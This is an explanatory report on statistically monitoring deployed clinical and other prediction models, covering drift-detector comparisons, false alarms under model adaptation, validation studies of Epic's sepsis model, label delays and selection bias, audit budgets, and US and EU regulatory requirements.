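Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change began and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread in stages.

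ADWIN, an older detector that compares recent data with earlier data, did better on every measure, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. PITMonitor's advantage is its guarantee over an unlimited period, which can't be shown in a simulation of 5,000 cases. The guarantee is still useful, because four of the other detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams at their default settings.

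PITMonitor's main limitation is that it can't detect constant miscalibration, because its null hypothesis is that nothing changes. For example, it raises no alarm if a model has always given a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, although an operator can see the direction by comparing the PITs from before and after the change. Farran notes that a sequential test by Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel targets miscalibration itself by checking whether PITs are uniform.

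A calibrated model could also lose all its resolution without setting off PITMonitor. If a software fault made the model predict the hospital's overall distribution of stays for every patient, the PITs would still be uniform.

Other tests target one kind of calibration error. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors the calibration slope of credit models, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate. The test takes the number of defaults each month as given and uses only which loans default, so a recession that raises the odds of default equally for all borrowers doesn't trigger it.

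### When the model learns from the monitored errors

The guarantees can fail if a model keeps learning after deployment. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models that predict 96 time steps ahead. An adapter corrected the forecasts using recent errors, while a conformal test martingale monitored the same errors and triggered protective action.

The first problem is that successive outcomes overlap. Suppose that each day the hospital forecasts its admissions over the next 30 days. Consecutive outcomes share 29 of their 30 days, so one busy week affects many errors in a row. Those errors aren't exchangeable even if nothing about the hospital has changed.

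Han and colleagues isolated this effect in simulations with no real change. The martingale reached its alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had separate outcomes, in line with its 5% limit, but in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. On real data such as electricity use, traffic and weather, it reached the alarm level in all 180 runs.

The errors of the original, frozen models also set off the alarm in all 45 runs, so learning from the monitored errors wasn't the only cause. Adaptation caused a separate problem in another simulation, where the martingale raised false alarms in all 60 runs because the adapter's noise estimate was still settling. With the noise estimate fixed, false alarms returned to between 1 and 3 of 60 runs.

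Using only every 96th error removes the overlap. On the real data, this cut the share of runs with an alarm from about 65% to 4%, averaged over the possible starting points. Han and colleagues don't claim that this restores the guarantee, because real errors can depend on one another for other reasons.

Adaptation can also hide a real change. After a sustained shift, the adapter corrected its forecasts within 96 steps, so its errors looked normal again. A detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen model's errors, but in none when it monitored the adapted model's. Adaptive conformal inference can hide a shift in the same way, so an operator who uses it should also record whether the original prediction sets would have missed the outcome.

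A false alarm can do damage if the system responds to it automatically. In one set of 450 runs, most with deliberately corrupted feedback, the alarm's full response made forecast errors grow out of control in 60. Part of that response reset the adapter's certainty about what it had learned, which gave new errors much more influence. Without this reset, errors grew out of control in only one run.

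### Interpreting an alarm and its absence

A 5% limit on false alarms caps the chance that the test raises an alarm when the model hasn't deteriorated, but more than 5% of the alarms it raises can still be false. Suppose 100 hospitals run the same test, the model deteriorates at ten of them, and all ten raise an alarm. On average, up to 4.5 of the other 90 will also raise one, so nearly a third of the alarms could be false.

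An alarm is evidence against the whole null hypothesis, which can be false even if the population hasn't changed. With 99 calibration patients, prediction sets designed to miss 10% of the time can easily have a true miss rate of 13% by chance. If a test of the 10% rate then raised an alarm, the alarm would be correct and the hospital should recalibrate, even though there would be no new strain for its doctors to find.

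The source of the labels may also have changed. When a language model grades other models, Li has this judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-graded answers. A change in the product can't affect those answers, so a change in their grades must come from the judge. The method correctly identified an unannounced update to the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter grading prompt also disrupted the main monitor, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

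A monitor that pools all groups can miss a failure in one of them. In Li's tests, a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline in quality on a single topic, while separate monitors for each topic did. Running ten monitors with a combined 5% limit on false alarms raises each alarm threshold from 20 to 200, which increases the typical delay by about 77%. Each monitor also receives only its own group's labels.

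The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against a failure when there are more labels and the failure is larger. If the hospital has used the three-way bet for 250 patients without an alarm, a miss rate of 30% throughout that period is very unlikely. A rate of 15% is still plausible, and the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence against the attack on 2% of patients.

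## What operators can monitor in practice

The label counts in the last section assume that the hospital eventually learns the right answer for a representative sample of its patients. In practice, the answers often come late, cover only some patients, or reflect treatment that the model itself prompted. Sepsis prediction has all three problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals use the same software to predict it. Several research groups have evaluated that software.

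### One sepsis model, many results

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorized any AI software for sepsis.

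In independent tests, this first version fell short of the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

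The result also depends on which scores the evaluation includes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports three AUROCs for version 1 on the same 77,582 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores from after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments.

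Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The model uses boosted decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had fine-tuned the model. The table compares the four systems, with each one's threshold set to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

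| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold score | Alerted encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, but the sites still differed a lot even after local fine-tuning. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues suggest the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient is admitted. The two sites with the higher AUROCs had more cases that began in the emergency department.

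These AUROCs use one score per encounter, but staff see a stream of alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version without local fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score for each patient and 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour. The threshold they used produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later, correct ones.

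### Is the score a probability?

None of these numbers measures calibration. Wong and colleagues included calibration plots for the four sites in a supplement, but their article gives no calibration error. Most of the studies Patel and colleagues reviewed reported no calibration metric either.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts. They compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis.

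| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Share of encounters | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

An ECE of 0.05 is large here because it exceeds the sepsis rate itself. In each row, the sepsis rate and the ECE add up to about 8%, as expected if the scores averaged about 8 and were too high at almost every level. The ECE would then differ between the definitions mainly because they count different numbers of cases. Part of the excess may also come from using the highest of many scores for each encounter.

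Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even among the patients with the highest scores, no more than half had sepsis. An alert can still be useful if the scores rank patients well and the threshold suits the local site. But a doctor who reads the score as a percentage will overestimate the risk. An operator who wants to monitor calibration first has to convert the scores into probabilities using local data.

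### Late labels

Sepsis labels come fairly quickly. At Mass General Brigham, half of the Sepsis-3 cases began within about four hours of arrival. Operators of a model that predicts 30-day survival have to wait a month for each label.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes monitoring a substitute measure that is available sooner, such as how well the 30-day model predicts five-day survival. This shortens the delay by 25 days, but it can miss a failure that affects only later deaths, or raise an alarm about early deaths when the 30-day predictions are still sound.

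Labels that arrive at different speeds cause another problem. A death is known the day it happens, but survival to day 30 is known only on day 30. An operator who counts labels as they arrive would see only deaths for the first month. Waiting until every patient admitted in a given week has been followed for 30 days fixes this, but it gives up the early information.

### Labels for only some patients

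Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Under this definition, a patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy, so a low score for that patient counts as correct. Alerts may also prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which could create labels that match the model's predictions. The sepsis rate at the four sites stayed close to its historical level, which suggests this effect was small there.

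The pneumonia score from the first section shows how large the error can be. It put 150 of 1,000 patients above 0.5, and 80 of them had pneumonia, as did 110 of the other 850. If doctors X-ray only the 150 patients above 0.5, the records contain only 80 cases, and the score appears to have caught all of them, although it caught 42%. Another 150 patients had a stated risk of 0.40, and all of them would count as healthy, although 45 were ill. Recalibrating on these records would push the stated risk for such patients towards zero, giving doctors even less reason to test them.

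Operators can correct for this by confirming the diagnosis in a random sample that includes patients with low scores. A 5% sample of the 850 is about 43 patients, of whom five or six should have pneumonia. Each case in the sample represents about 20 in the full group, so the estimate is about 110 missed cases. With so few cases in the sample, though, the estimate could easily be 70 or 150.

An audit also means testing people whose doctors see no reason to test them. A phone call or a review of their records is cheaper and spares them an X-ray, but it will miss some mild cases.

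### Treatment that changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication. Doctors respond to the warning, and only 20 of the patients develop it. A calibration check compares the predicted 40% with the observed 20%, so a sound model looks badly overconfident, and the apparent error grows as doctors prevent more complications.

Automatic recalibration would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 20%. If doctors then treated fewer of these patients, complications would become more common, and the next recalibration would raise the prediction again. An underestimate is harder to notice, because a model that predicts 20% for patients whose untreated risk is 40% looks calibrated if treatment halves the risk.

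*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reviews several remedies. The most direct is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients, so that it can't affect their treatment. Suppose a hospital does this for 10 of its 200 patients a day, and one of those 10 has a stated risk of 40%. By the formula in the last section, the hospital would need about 140 such patients, or almost five months, to detect that the 40% should be 30%. If warnings prevent a complication in 20 of every 100 such patients, withholding them for all 140 would lead to about 28 more complications. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding output becomes harder to justify once the model is part of standard care.

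A hospital can instead track whether patients do better overall. But patient outcomes also depend on the season, whether doctors act on the model's predictions, and whether they have an effective treatment. Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary prediction model often associates treatment with higher risk, which widens the gap between predictions and outcomes further.

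Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. For patients with alerts, the formula is

risk without the model = observed rate + b / a,

where a is the share of all patients who get an alert and b is the number of events the model prevents, divided by the number of all patients. To estimate b, multiply the share of patients treated by the drop in risk that treatment brings, then take the difference between the periods after and before deployment.

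If the 100 patients with alerts in the example belong to a group of 1,000, a is 0.10. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points on average and the share treated rises from 4% to 12%, b is 0.25 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02. The risk without the model is then 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which matches the model's prediction.

In simulations where the model's true performance never changed, the measured share of alerts followed by an event was about 65% too low after the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected share stayed close to the true value.

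The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how much treatment lowers the risk, which the hospital can't fully check from its records. If treatment lowers the risk by only 12.5 points, the true risk without the model was 30%, and the formula makes an overconfident model look calibrated. The method also assumes one prediction per patient and a model that affects treatment only through alerts. Epic's model updates its score every 15 minutes, so the current method doesn't fit it.

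A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem because staff never see the scores. Patel and colleagues recommend one before any deployment, but it can't show what happens afterward. Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions silently because their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

### A label budget

An operator can work out in advance how long a random audit would take to reveal a problem. If the software makes 200 decisions a day and the hospital checks a random 5% of them, it gets 10 labels a day. Collecting the 245 labels needed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would take about 25 days. The table uses the best-case label counts from the last section.

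| New miss rate | Labels needed | Days with 5% audited | Days with 20% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 15% | 245 | 25 | 6 |
| 11.8% | 1,750 | 175 | 44 |

The wait for each label adds to the detection time. If a diagnosis takes 30 days to confirm, the alarm for a 15% miss rate comes after about 55 days. By then the software has made 11,000 decisions and about 550 more misses than the hospital had accepted. Auditing 20% of decisions would save 19 of the 55 days, but if each check takes a doctor 15 minutes, it would also raise the audit work from 2.5 to 10 hours a day. When labels are this slow, using a substitute outcome that is known sooner may save more time than auditing more decisions.

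Detecting a problem in a small group takes either more time or more checks. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients gets one label a day, so the same rise in its miss rate takes about eight months to detect. Auditing half of the group cuts this back to 25 days but adds nine checks a day. The hospital then has to weight the results when it calculates the overall miss rate, because each audited patient in the group represents two patients, while every other audited patient represents 20.

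The audit has to select cases at random. If staff can skip complicated patients, or if the audit includes only complete records, the sample has the same selection bias as the labels it was supposed to replace.

### Signals and responses

Operators can monitor some signals, such as the alert rate, before labels are available. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case in 2020. The share of patients who triggered alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts a day.

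The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which could have left them with sicker patients on average. The pause could be justified either way, because staff couldn't follow up on so many alerts.

The table lists five signals and a reasonable first response to each.

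| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | The mix of cases or the way staff record them has changed | Whether answers are worse; new diseases with familiar findings | Look for the cause, audit more cases, send unfamiliar ones to human review |
| Growing prediction sets | The model finds it harder to rule answers out | Confident mistakes, which leave sets short | Abstain when a set is too long to be useful |
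| Disagreement between models | Cases on which the training data don't settle the answer | Mistakes that the models share | Human review of those cases |
| Audited miss rate | Whether the sets still keep their promised coverage | Small increases, failures in small groups, anything newer than the latest labels | Recalibrate, or withdraw the system if the rise is large |
| Subgroup calibration | Which groups get risks that are too high or too low | Groups that nobody listed or that have few labels | Recalibrate for the group, or retrain if the ranking is also poor |

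Abstention and human review suit problems that affect individual cases. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor that indicates whether a radiologist should have more, the same or less confidence in another model's output. The radiologist can then accept the result, look more closely or ask a colleague. False warnings take up attention and can reduce trust in the whole system.

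If the software abstains on 10% of 200 decisions a day, staff have to decide 20 more cases. These reviews produce labels, but only for cases that looked difficult, so they can't replace the random audit.

Recalibration is enough if the model still ranks patients well. If the AUROC on audited cases has fallen sharply, recalibration can only move the stated risks closer to the base rate, and the model needs retraining. Retraining takes many more labels, and the developer has to correct them for selection and treatment first, or the new model will learn the distortions these cause. The developer also needs a new calibration set and new alert thresholds, and has to restart the monitors.

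Withdrawing the model is the right response when its errors are causing harm faster than anyone can repair it. The hospital needs a way to work without the model and someone with the authority to switch it off at short notice. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, urged buyers of AI devices to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate such devices after deployment.

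### What regulators require

In the US, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to their devices. But a gradual loss of calibration may never produce an event that anyone would report.

The FDA's most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a January 2025 draft marked as nonbinding and not for implementation, so it doesn't require anyone to monitor their models. According to MedTech Dive, it covers monitoring after deployment because models may drift, "or become less accurate over time", which describes accuracy rather than calibration. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its B-list, for guidance that the agency intends to publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had included AI in its guidance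 priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA is still gathering public comment on how to measure and manage the performance of AI devices (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). In August 2026, it also requested feedback on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them on the market (FDA, 2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

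Under US rules, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes to a device, and then doesn't need a new submission for each one, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Such a plan could cover regular recalibration, provided that the device remains safe and effective.

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after the system is on the market. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must monitor its operation and suspend its use if the hospital has reason to think the system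 presents a risk.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 and to other high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and December 2027 at the latest for the other uses.

None of the three articles mentions calibration. A provider could report calibration error as one of its accuracy metrics, but it could instead report the AUROC, which does not measure calibration.
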